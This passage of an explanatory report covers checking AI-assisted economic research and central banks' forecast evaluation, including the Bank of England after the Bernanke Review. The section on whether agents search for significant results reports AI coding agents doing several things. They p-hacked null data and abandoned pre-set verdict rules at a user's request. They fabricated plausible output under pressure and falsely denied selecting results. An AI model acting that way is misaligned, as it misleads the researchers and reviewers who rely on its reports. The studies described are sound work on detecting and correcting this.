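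Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this point. Even when a model's labels are close to the truth, a regression that uses them can be misleading, because the remaining errors may be related to the other variables. The researchers also had five OpenAI models label news headlines from 2019 about listed companies as positive, negative or neutral, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to the companies' later share returns. Changing only the model or the prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its sign. Lane's warning about question wording therefore applies to the final estimate as well as to the scores.

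### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Ludwig and colleagues recommend an old econometric remedy. A person labels a small random sample of the texts, called a validation sample, and the researcher uses it to estimate and subtract the bias.

The calculation is simplest when the label is the outcome. Suppose the question is whether officials sound more hawkish when inflation is above target. According to the model's labels, the share of hawkish speeches is 24 percentage points higher at such times. An economist then reads 250 randomly chosen speeches, and the researcher computes the model's label minus the economist's for each, counting hawkish as 1 and dovish as 0. If this difference is on average 6 points lower when inflation is above target, the corrected estimate is

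24 − (−6) = 30 percentage points

When the label is the explanatory variable, as in the bond yield example, the formula is different, but the researcher still needs a validation sample.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of US congressional bills that trained annotators had already labelled by topic. They drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, model, prompt and explanatory variable. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased. The corrected ones were close to the target on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Results were similar with only 125 human labels. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than estimates from the human labels alone, so the model's labels were useful despite their errors. Correction also gives researchers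 less to gain from trying prompts until one produces a welcome result, because the corrected estimates have the same target whichever prompt is used.

The validation sample has to be random. If the economist reads only the clearest speeches, or only last year's, the errors there may differ from those in the rest. But a random sample can contain too few cases of a rare class. If 2% of the speeches discuss exchange rates, a random sample of 250 will include about five of them.

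The method also requires human labels that the researcher would trust if people could label every text. That is reasonable for the topic of a bill, but less clearly so for a speech that warns about inflation yet supports leaving interest rates unchanged, because two economists might label it differently. The correction moves the estimate towards what the human labellers would have found, including their mistakes. For example, an economist who remembers that rates rose in 2022 may read a 2021 speech with the same hindsight as the model.

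Comparing several models is not a reliable substitute for paying people to check the results. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same company earnings calls on 13 measures. The models' disagreement had no significant relation to any of five outcomes, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume. If ambiguous calls had caused the disagreement, analysts and investors should have disagreed more after those calls too, so much of it seems to come from the models themselves. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, because they learn from overlapping training text and can share errors.

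### 158 AI runs and 164 human teams

An AI agent that runs a complete study chooses how to measure things, which data to drop and which model to estimate. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared such choices with those of human researchers. In an earlier project, 164 human teams had each used the same 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index, to estimate the annual change in six features of the market. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected 158 complete sets of results. The trading data were confidential, so the agent saw only a description of them and wrote code for the researchers to run on their own computers.

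The table gives the median estimate, in percent a year, and the widths of the ranges that contain the middle half and the middle 80% of the estimates, in percentage points. The AI figure comes first in each cell.

| Annual change in | Median, AI / human | Middle half, AI / human | Middle 80%, AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 |
| Realized bid-ask spread, a trading cost | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 |
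| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
| Clients' realized bid-ask spread | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 |
| Share of client trades made at the market price | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates are generally less dispersed. The range covering the middle 80% of estimates is narrower for AI on five of the six questions, but the range covering the middle half is clearly narrower on only three. The AI runs stood out mostly because they produced fewer extreme values, not because they agreed closely on every question.

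The AI runs also made much more uniform choices than the human teams. On the two questions examined in detail, market efficiency and clients' share of volume, all 158 runs fitted a trend line to the data, while around 60% of the human teams averaged relative changes instead. About a third of the human teams removed or limited outliers, but none of the AI runs did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices, so switching to another OpenAI model would probably not have revealed the pattern.

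"Errors" in the paper's title means departures from what the human teams did, and those teams were not always right. Some of them averaged daily percentage changes and scaled the result up to a year, which biases the estimate downwards and can produce absurdly large declines. The AI runs avoided this. Menkveld (2026), in a summary also titled *AI "Errors"*, calls this departure a benevolent error and accepts that it is debatable whether humans should be the gold standard.

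The exception in the table, the share of client trades made at the market price, looks more like a real fault. In about a tenth of the AI runs, the estimated growth in this share was 120% or more a year, which no share can sustain for long without exceeding 100%. When Huang and colleagues recomputed the estimates from a standardized version of each run's recorded choices, the middle 80% of the AI results spanned only 0.5 points, so those choices don't explain the huge estimates. A mistake in the code or the units seems more likely.

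### When several answers are defensible

Most disagreement between analysts doesn't have such a simple cause. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents, which run on Anthropic's models, about 7 billion trades and price quotes for a large US share fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent worked alone and estimated annual trends in six features of the market, such as trading volume and volatility. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points for the quoted bid-ask spread and 10.69 for volume.

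Nearly all of the disagreement about volume came from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Those that used dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that used shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume is shares traded times their price, and the two figures together imply that the price rose by roughly 11% a year. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who saw only one of these studies would have no reason to suspect that an equally competent analysis of the same data had found the opposite.

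It is hard to say whether these agents disagreed more than people would, since no human teams analysed the same data. In the European project, the spread between human teams was about as large as a typical estimate's standard error, which measures the uncertainty within one analysis. The spread among Gao and Xiao's agents ranged from 0.6 to 15 times the standard error. But standard errors depend on the sample and the method, so the higher multiples don't show that agents are less consistent than people.

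Agents can also agree because they share a habit. When Gao and Xiao ran the same task with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares, and the spread for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7, even though the question was just as ambiguous. Anthropic's models split similarly over how to measure market efficiency. All agents running on Opus chose one measure, while 87% of those running on Sonnet chose another.

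Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents' results closer together. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change their measure, but the overall spread barely changed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread among those using the same type of measure by 80% to 99%, largely because they imitated the reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

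A third experiment complicates the claim that agents explore fewer methods than people. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 specifications per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and most of the agents' estimates were similar to the teams' estimates. Unlike the agent in *AI "Errors"*, these agents could inspect the data and search the web. That may explain part of the difference in results, though the models and the subject also differed.

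Published studies by human researchers also leave out alternative analyses. Gao and Xiao had AI agents re-estimate the main results of ten papers from a leading management journal, using 1,755 alternative specifications. In most of the papers, the majority of specifications gave an effect with the same sign as the published one, but far fewer were also statistically significant, and in two papers none were. The choices that mattered most were largely missing from the published text. An AI agent decided which specifications counted as valid, so the original researchers might dispute some of them.

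### Do agents search for significant results?

A spread of defensible results is more troubling when the analyst chooses among them after seeing the results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A test fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result (a p-value of 0.05 or less) about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases. Running 15 independent tests and reporting the best one would produce the lowest of these rates.

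The prompt invited this behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how an agent would behave when it has to estimate one fully specified regression. But a user's wishes can influence the conclusion even when the estimates don't change. When Alizadeh and colleagues instructed agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Telling agents that they held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their estimates or verdicts. In this respect they did better than the human researchers, whose results were related to their views.

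Pressure to reach an expected result can also lead AI agents to make up results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents had correctly concluded that they could not complete an analysis. When prompts stressed the expected result, they used numbers from the published paper to fill the gaps with plausible but wrong output.

There is also some evidence of this from ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff analyse experiments. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings. The company now audits completed sessions for searches for favourable results. The paper also cites research by Asher and colleagues in which agents refused to search for statistically significant results but complied when the user framed the request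 differently.

Because an agent is software, a reviewer can reset it and run it again, which is impossible with a human researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct p-values. They rerun the agent with the same prompt on random subsets of the data and check how often it picks the original analysis again. Suppose it does so in 60% of the reruns in which that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and in 30% of reruns overall. The ratio is 2, so they would double a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, this correction lowered the rate of false findings to about 5%.

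The correction works only if the agent returns to the same analysis reasonably often, and only for choices that the agent made. If the user rewrote the prompt three times after seeing disappointing results, replaying the last prompt won't detect those revisions. The agent's own account can't replace the correction, because some agents in the study claimed not to be selecting results when they were. Their adjustments for multiple testing didn't solve the problem either, because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

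### Mistakes that run without a warning

An analysis can also go wrong with no search and no pressure from the user. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, distinguish loud failures, in which a script stops or leaves out results, from silent ones, in which it runs but returns a wrong value. Using an agent instead of a chatbot eliminated almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones, so most of the remaining failures were silent.

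*Fail Loudly* (2026) found a similar pattern in general data analysis. Of 580 agent runs that scored zero on three sets of test tasks, 405 (69.8%) delivered a normal-looking result without reporting any problem, even though the agent already checked its work repeatedly. One produced a tidy 25-row table whose rows didn't match up correctly. The 69.8% is a share of failed runs, not of all runs.

Survey data create many opportunities for such mistakes. One of the surveys in the immigration study recorded household income as 999,996 when a respondent gave no answer. A script that treated this number as a real income would still run normally. If the average income among those who answered were 30,000 and 1% of respondents didn't answer, the script would compute an average of about 39,700.

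The choice of model greatly affects how accurately AI prepares data. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models that can run on a researcher's own computer on preparing data from a survey that follows the same people over time. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced plausible variables, but the data contained errors that only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed. The researchers' test regressions gave exactly the same coefficients with data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, as with the correct data.

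### What a reviewer should ask for

A check should start with the code, because a written description of the method is not enough to reproduce the numbers. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the description alone, about 1% or fewer matched exactly, though the agents got the sign and significance right for 69% to 78% of them. With the original code, the agents reproduced all 72. Reproducing the numbers shows only that the code produces them, so somebody still has to read the code for mistakes.

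A reviewer also needs both the raw and the cleaned data. Tracing a few records from one to the other and counting rows before and after each step can reveal a bad merge or a missing-value code that the script treated as a number. If a language model labelled the data, the reviewer should ask for the exact model version, the prompt and the human-labelled validation sample. If the data are confidential, the institution can run the agent's code itself, as Huang and colleagues did.

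The log should list every specification the agent tried and every prompt the user gave, including those from abandoned sessions. The software should create the log automatically, as in Shin's protocol, since an agent's summary may leave things out. The log should also show what rule the researcher set for reaching a conclusion and when they set it.

Finally, the reviewer should ask for reruns in fresh sessions with the same prompt, including some with another company's model. If the results differ, the reviewer should be able to find which choice caused the difference from the log and code, and the report can then give both answers and explain why they differ. If the results agree, the agents may still tend to make the same choices, so an economist should ask which reasonable alternatives none of them tried. Reruns rarely cost enough to justify skipping them. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on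 450 agent runs, and at that rate 20 reruns would cost about $70.

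## How do central banks and other policy institutions check model outputs?

Unlike reviewers of an academic study, a central bank has to finish its checks by a fixed publication date, so it needs a routine that works under time pressure. In outline, staff check the data, compare the main model with simpler ones, let colleagues who did not build the model challenge the result, add their own judgement and send the forecast to senior officials for approval. Once the outcome is known, staff evaluate the forecast. The Bank of England has described its version in unusual detail, after one of the largest forecast errors in its history.

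In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall back towards its 2% target. But inflation was 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bank raised its forecast for that quarter to 3.4% in November 2021, 5.8% in February 2022, 10.2% in May and 13.1% in August.

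In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He conducted about 60 interviews and spent three weeks at the Bank. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) was only mildly critical of the forecasts' accuracy. Other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly, which suggested that global shocks were mainly responsible. The most serious problems he found were in the tools staff used to produce the forecast. He made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them.

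### From the data to a published forecast

Data checks compare each input with its source and look for missing, duplicated or implausible values. They can catch an outdated release of a series, or an annualized growth rate in a column of quarterly rates, before it reaches a model. Bernanke found that some of the Bank of England's key software was out of date. He recommended that every series have a clear definition and source, and that data flow into the models automatically where possible. Automation helps because a small risk of a copying mistake adds up over many series, as it does over the steps of an agent's task.

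Data checks can confirm that staff copied an official statistic correctly, but they can't correct errors in the statistic itself. For example, the samples in Britain's Labour Force Survey have shrunk, which makes the published unemployment rate more volatile and uncertain.

The next check is to compare the main forecast with those of simple models. The Bank regularly uses a Bayesian vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts 20 variables from their joint past behaviour. If the main forecast puts GDP growth at 4% and every simple model predicts about 1.5%, somebody has to find out why. The cause may be a mistake with units, or the main forecast may use information that the simple models lack. In the pandemic, for instance, staff judgement made the Bank's short-term GDP forecasts much more accurate than mechanical ones. The comparison can't catch an error that all the models share;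 for example, none of them could have predicted in late 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine.

Colleagues who did not build the main model can question its assumptions. The Bank of England's main model, COMPASS, derives the behaviour of households and firms from economic theory. Bernanke concluded that COMPASS had significant shortcomings and that staff were too busy with the current forecast to maintain it properly. Years of makeshift fixes had also made the whole system unwieldy. He wanted the Bank to assign staff to re-estimate the models, test them against alternative scenarios and discuss them with forecasters, policymakers and outside experts.

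Two of Bernanke's more specific recommendations show what challenging a model's assumptions can catch. He recommended that a new framework should not assume that people's long-term inflation expectations always stay near the target, and that it should allow for prices pushing up wages as well as wages pushing up prices. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* argues that the Bank first treated the inflation surge as temporary probably because it had too much faith in stable expectations. Data and arithmetic checks would not flag such an assumption, and a challenger with the same training as the model's builders might not either. Bernanke noted that if methods were partly to blame for the errors, central banks in general shared the deficiencies.

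Staff and policymakers then adjust the model's output. They should record each adjustment separately, because otherwise no one can tell from the final forecast how much the adjustments helped or hurt. Suppose the model forecasts inflation of 2.4% and staff add 0.6 points because firms are planning price rises, so the published forecast is 3.0%. If inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the adjustment helped, because the forecast was 0.5 points too low instead of 1.1. If inflation turns out to be 2.2%, the adjustment made the forecast worse.

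A record of judgements can also show when staff keep correcting a model's output instead of fixing the model. If they add 0.6 points eight quarters in a row, the model is probably wrong. Bernanke saw this danger at the Bank, where he thought human judgements could "paper over problems with the models". He also criticized incrementalism, the practice of starting each forecast from the previous one and changing it slightly. Both habits can make staff slower to notice that the economy has changed.

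The Bank's new method partly reconstructs the role judgement played in past forecasts. Abiry and colleagues run a "hands-free" version of COMPASS, without staff adjustments, on the data available at each date. The gap between its forecast and the published one reflects the Bank's many other models as well as judgement, so it is a cruder measure of judgement than a log of individual adjustments.

In the last step before publication, a majority of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee must now agree that the staff's projections are a reasonable baseline. Until recently the forecast represented the committee's "best collective judgement", a stronger endorsement. In either case the forecast is conditional, and the members who approve it may not believe all the conditions. For example, the Bank takes the future path of interest rates from financial markets, and government spending and taxes from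 announced plans. If markets expect a looser budget that the government has not yet announced, they may also expect higher interest rates. The forecast then includes the higher rates without the extra spending, so it will probably understate GDP growth.

Approval gives senior people a chance to question such assumptions. In August 2022 the Bank's central forecast assumed that energy prices would stay high, and it put inflation at 9.5% in the third quarter of 2023. The committee also considered a scenario in which energy prices fell in line with the futures market, so it could see how the forecast would change if the assumption was wrong. From November the Bank used market prices in its central forecast. Inflation in the third quarter of 2023 was 6.7%, and the energy assumption probably explains part of the gap.

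### Separating bad luck from bad method

Evaluation starts once there is an outcome to compare with the forecast. The Bank generally uses the figure available about three years after the first release, because GDP and labour market data are revised so often. (The outcome for consumer price inflation is essentially final when it first appears.)

To estimate how much of the 8.2-point error was due to energy, staff put the actual path of energy prices into COMPASS and recalculated the August 2021 forecast. This reduced the error by about 4 points, and other global factors explained most of the rest. Staff ran this simulation on a version of the model whose treatment of energy they had improved after the crisis, so the result depends on how accurate that treatment is. The shocks alone also cannot explain why the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after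 2022.

For longer records the Bank tests for bias, efficiency and relative accuracy. A forecast is biased if it is too high or too low on average. Staff test for this with the equation

e(t) = β + u(t)

where e(t) is the forecast error in quarter t, β is the average error and u(t) is what remains. The estimate of β is simply the mean of the errors. They divide it by its standard error:

t-statistic = β / SE(β)

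Suppose the inflation forecast errors in eight quarters are 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.0 and 0.3 percentage points. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.267, so the standard error is 0.267/√8 ≈ 0.094 and the t-statistic is about 2.6. With eight observations, a t-statistic above about 2.4 is significant at the 5% level. Inflation exceeded the forecasts by more than chance would easily explain, and adding a quarter of a point to each forecast would have made them more accurate.

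This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. But year-ahead forecasts overlap, so a single energy shock can cause errors in four consecutive forecasts. The Bank therefore uses standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby quarters. If this made the standard error in the example 50% larger, the t-statistic would fall to about 1.8 and the bias would no longer be significant.

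A large shock can also hide a bias. If the example included a ninth quarter with an error of 4 points, the average error would rise from 0.25 to 0.67, but the standard error would rise proportionally more and the t-statistic would drop to 1.6. The test would then find no significant bias, although the first eight forecasts are unchanged.

The Bank's average forecast errors varied widely by period. Between 2015 and 2025, wage growth was on average 1.1 percentage points higher than the Bank had forecast two years earlier. But it was 0.8 points below forecast in 2015–19 and 3.1 points above in 2022–25, so adding 1.1 points to every forecast would have made those for 2015–19 worse. Inflation was close to the two-year forecasts before the pandemic and 3.9 points above them afterwards. The alternative models had similar biases for wages and inflation after 2020, which suggests that the shocks contributed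 at least as much to the errors as the Bank's methods did.

### Could the Bank have predicted its own errors?

A forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it with information available at the time. Nobody can test this against all the information in the world, so the Bank mostly checks whether the forecasts' own history would have helped. One test fits the equation

outcome = a + b × forecast + u

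If the forecasts are efficient, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is 0.5, the forecasts swing too widely, and halving each one's distance from the average would have improved them.

Another test relates errors to revisions:

error = α + β × latest revision + u

Suppose that when staff raise an inflation forecast by 1 percentage point, the outcome is on average 0.4 points above the revised forecast. Then β is 0.4, and staff have been underreacting to news. If β is negative, they have been overreacting.

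Staff also check whether earlier revisions predict the last one. If a forecaster who has raised the estimate for a quarter three times in a row usually raises it again, the earlier changes were too small. The incrementalism Bernanke described would produce this pattern.

The Bank of England ran eight tests of these kinds on each of four variables. At the 5% level, unemployment forecasts failed seven of the eight and inflation forecasts failed one. If all the forecasts had been efficient, we would expect one or two failures in 32 tests by chance. Chance could therefore explain the single inflation failure, but probably not the seven for unemployment.

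Failing such a test doesn't mean a better forecast was easy to produce. When Abiry and colleagues ran the revision test on two simple statistical models of unemployment, both failed too. Most of their alternative models also failed the test of GDP forecasts that checks a and b, perhaps because statisticians revise GDP so much.

A more demanding test is whether forecasts of one variable predict errors in forecasts of another. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank had tended to underestimate how much real wage growth raises inflation. This is more useful to a modeller than the average error because it identifies the relationship that may need correcting. However, the results are sensitive to the period studied and how outliers are treated, and a third variable could be driving both wages and inflation.

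### Was the Bank more accurate than a simple model?

The Bank measures relative accuracy by dividing a competitor's root mean squared error by its own. A ratio above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. These are some of its results for 2015–25.

| Variable and competitor | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, simple autoregressive model | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
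| Inflation, hands-free COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation, outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, simple autoregressive model | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment, simple autoregressive model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's extra data and judgement made its inflation and GDP forecasts much more accurate for the current quarter, and somewhat more accurate a year ahead, than an equation that uses only the variable's own past. Further ahead, the Bank and the equation were about equally accurate. For unemployment, the pattern was reversed. The Bank did much worse than the equation in the short run, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic job support scheme.

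Hands-free COMPASS looks slightly better than the published inflation forecasts two and three years ahead, but this does not necessarily mean that judgement did harm, because the comparison uses the 2025 version of the model. Staff gave it only the data available at each past date, but they had designed its new energy section after seeing the energy crisis, which introduces a mild look-ahead bias through the model's design.

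The Bank uses the Diebold-Mariano test to judge whether a difference in accuracy between two forecasters could be due to chance. For each quarter, staff subtract one forecaster's squared error from the other's, then test whether the average difference is zero, much as in the test for bias. The sample is small. There were only 31 three-year forecasts of inflation to score, and a period of 11 years contains fewer than four three-year stretches that do not overlap. Coroneo (2026) evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts separately in *Forecasting for monetary policy* and reached a similar conclusion to the Bank's, that the forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large errors.

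Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, argues in the foreword to the evaluation report that a forecast should be judged mainly by whether it helps the committee to discuss the outlook, make good decisions and explain them, rather than by its accuracy. That is reasonable for a forecast that deliberately assumes an interest rate path the committee may not expect. But this standard makes the forecasting process harder to hold to account, because there is no standard statistical test for the quality of a discussion.

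The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the UK budget, has published a review of its forecasts every year since 2011. Its 2024 review led to plans for better treatment of indirect energy costs and new wage equations. Norway's central bank has built evaluation into its forecasting software, which combines a very large number of models and scores them in real time.

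### Machine-learning models beside staff forecasts

Since late 2022, the European Central Bank has run a machine-learning model called a quantile regression forest alongside its inflation projections. The model uses 60 indicators of expectations, costs, activity and financial conditions. It is related to the random forest, but estimates a range of possible outcomes as well as an average. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, explain that staff use this range to judge the risks around the official projection. If the projection lies near the bottom of the range, then by the model's estimates inflation may well turn out higher than projected.

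In 2025 it gave this signal for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, in the second and fourth quarters. Core inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points above the projection in both quarters. Projections nearer the middle of the range were closer to the outcome.

That result is encouraging, but it covers only four quarters. If those two were the only quarters with a clear overshoot, someone picking two of the four at random would have found them one time in six. Some of the model's ranges also drew on data that the projections could not have used, because the model is updated several times a quarter, while ECB and national central bank staff make their projections once. The model and the projections are not fully independent either, since staff have used the model to help produce the short-term inflation forecast. Arce and colleagues do not say whether a signal ever changed a projection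 or an interest rate decision.

Since 2023, economists at the Czech National Bank and a random forest have each estimated GDP growth for the current quarter on the same day with the same data. The economists combine all the bank's models with their own judgement, while nobody adjusts the random forest's estimate. The bank's governor, Aleš Michl, said in a lecture at Kyoto University on 13 November 2026 that the average error was 0.21 percentage points for the economists and 0.22 for the random forest. The bank's *Governor’s speeches and interviews* page lists the lecture as "AI forecasts GDP as well as economists".

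The bank recorded both forecasts before the outcome was known, so neither could have benefited from a contaminated back-test. But a comparison that began in 2023 covers at most 15 quarters. If the difference between the two errors typically varied by 0.1 points from quarter to quarter, its average would have a standard error of about 0.026 points. The data would then be consistent with the machine being 0.04 points better than the economists or 0.06 points worse. Machine learning may also have contributed to the economists' figure, if the models they combine include the random forest. EconoTimes reports that Michl expects the machine to be better than the economists soon, although he also said that "the judge remains human".

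Nothing like the pandemic has occurred since 2023, and random forests are particularly weak at forecasting in such periods. Each tree predicts an average of outcomes in its training data, so a standard forest trained on quarters in which GDP never fell by more than 3% cannot forecast a fall of 9%, however bad the indicators are. The range predicted by a quantile regression forest cannot extend beyond the training outcomes either. Economists know when a government has closed the shops, so an override would be easy to justify in this case, provided that staff record it.

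The Czech bank has also used a quantile regression forest to forecast inflation. Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* that its forecasts were more accurate with weights that change over time than with the usual mean or median.

The Czech National Bank had a less positive experience with language models. In early 2025, it tested how well models from OpenAI and Grok could have forecast Czech inflation a year ahead between 2019 and 2024. They could not yet replace traditional methods, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool*. The bank's own account, *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, calls the exercise a first demonstration and draws no definitive conclusions. It lists as an advantage that AI models do not depend on any particular economic theory. This seems doubtful for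 language models, since much of the text about inflation they were trained on was written by economists working from particular theories.

### What institutions do about language models

A central bank can't score a paragraph about bank lending with a root mean squared error, as it can an inflation forecast, so the safeguards for language models concentrate on what goes into the model and who reads its output. Araujo and colleagues describe these safeguards in a bulletin of the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the Bank for International Settlements.

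Institutions can restrict a model to a set of verified documents and require it to cite the ones it used, so that readers can trace its claims. Together these safeguards should catch most invented sources, but they will not catch an answer that accurately quotes the wrong inflation measure. Other measures protect confidential data but do not make outputs more accurate. Some central banks run smaller models on their own computers, and the Czech central bank has a rule that sets which data may leave its systems.

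Araujo and colleagues call for careful workflow design, systematic testing, validation, staff training, continued monitoring and rigorous human oversight when institutions use AI agents. They give the example of a statistical office in which one agent flags suspicious values, another estimates missing ones and a third checks the estimates, with people validating the results as needed. The advice is sensible, but the bulletin describes experience and does not measure how many errors any of these safeguards prevent. They also say that rules for governing AI in central banks are still evolving.

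For one study in the bulletin, researchers at the Bank of Italy compared summaries written by people with those written by language models. More educated readers, and those who knew the bank's *Economic Bulletin* well, tended to prefer the human ones. A bank that tested its summaries only on general readers might therefore miss faults that its regular readers would notice.

The IMF has gone further and measured how often language models agree with its own economists. Ganum and Atashbar tested the models on questions about how well the IMF's country reports covered the links between the financial sector and the wider economy. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a report used indicators of the financial sector's health, and others required a rating. The table shows how often the more advanced models agreed with the economists.

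| Type of answer | Reports from 2022–23 | Reports from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 72–79% | 76–81% |
| Rating | 44–74% | 71–75% |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the economists and the model each independently answered "yes" to 80% of questions, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The true share of "yes" answers may be different, but without it we can't say how impressive 80% agreement is. It would also help to know how often two economists agree.

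The models' answers were fairly consistent. When the researchers repeated the test with the same model, prompt and settings, 93% of the yes-or-no answers and 83% of the ratings were the same. This makes the exercise reproducible, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The models also gave a confidence score for each answer, which averaged between 81% and 88% for the 2024 reports. Scores were only slightly lower on open-ended questions, where the models' answers matched the economists' less often. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of the likely mistakes.

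The most troubling result for a reviewer is that the models' ratings were higher than the economists' and less spread out. The IMF could correct ratings that were only too high by subtracting the average difference, but that wouldn't make weak reports easier to find if a model gives nearly every report four out of five. Newer models and better prompts, which included examples of economists' reasoning and of high and low ratings, improved the results, though some optimism remained. Ganum and Atashbar conclude that the models can assist with such reviews, and the figures support that more than they support replacing the reviewers.

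### Written rules, and evidence that they work

Commercial banks have had formal guidance on model risk for much longer. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued an influential version in 2011. Under it, banks should have their models validated by people independent of those who built them, monitor the models in use and compare their output with outcomes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles in 2023 for banks that use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. Both documents set out what supervisors expect and are not laws, and regulators revise such guidance from time to time. They were written for supervised banks' models, such as those that predict loan losses, not for a central bank's own inflation forecast.

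The UK Treasury's Aqua Book, first published in 2015, is guidance for government departments and their agencies on analysis that informs government decisions. It sets out separate roles for the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst and the person who assures its quality, and it calls for more checking where more is at stake. It would apply to a ministry's costing of a tax cut, whether a civil servant or a language model wrote the first draft, but it doesn't govern how the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee approves a forecast.

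An institution may not follow its published rules, and its forecasts may not improve even if it does. The Bank of England had publicly reviewed its forecast errors almost every year for more than a decade when Bernanke found outdated software and poorly maintained models. An internal evaluation in 2015 had already found bias in its unemployment forecasts, but over the next ten years the Bank continued to forecast too much unemployment on average at every horizon.

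Since the Bernanke Review, the Bank has improved how its models treat energy, adjusted how quickly interest rates affect the economy in its policy analysis, and begun to monitor supply conditions more often. It will take time to find out whether these changes have improved the forecasts. The new version of COMPASS entered the forecasting system in February 2025, so its first three-year forecasts are for early 2028. The Bank prefers to judge forecasts against GDP data that is three years old, which won't exist for that quarter until 2031.

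## Can AI systems check each other's economic work?

The Bank of England's routine depends on people who have time to question the numbers. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argues that AI can now get its facts right without such people. He told Irwin that AI systems, "if done properly", are now "better than any human" in factual reliability, and that with fact-checking agents "what comes out is completely reliable". He attributes continuing worries about hallucination to outdated or incompetent use.

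There is a good case that AI systems can check each other's economic work. A system can fetch a figure from a database instead of recalling it. Software can compare every number in every briefing with its source, which few institutions have the staff to do. The human record is also not hard to beat, since Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged discrepancies in 78% of the published articles it recomputed. In LiveMacroEval, a team of agents that included a verifier did better than a single agent, though only over two months.

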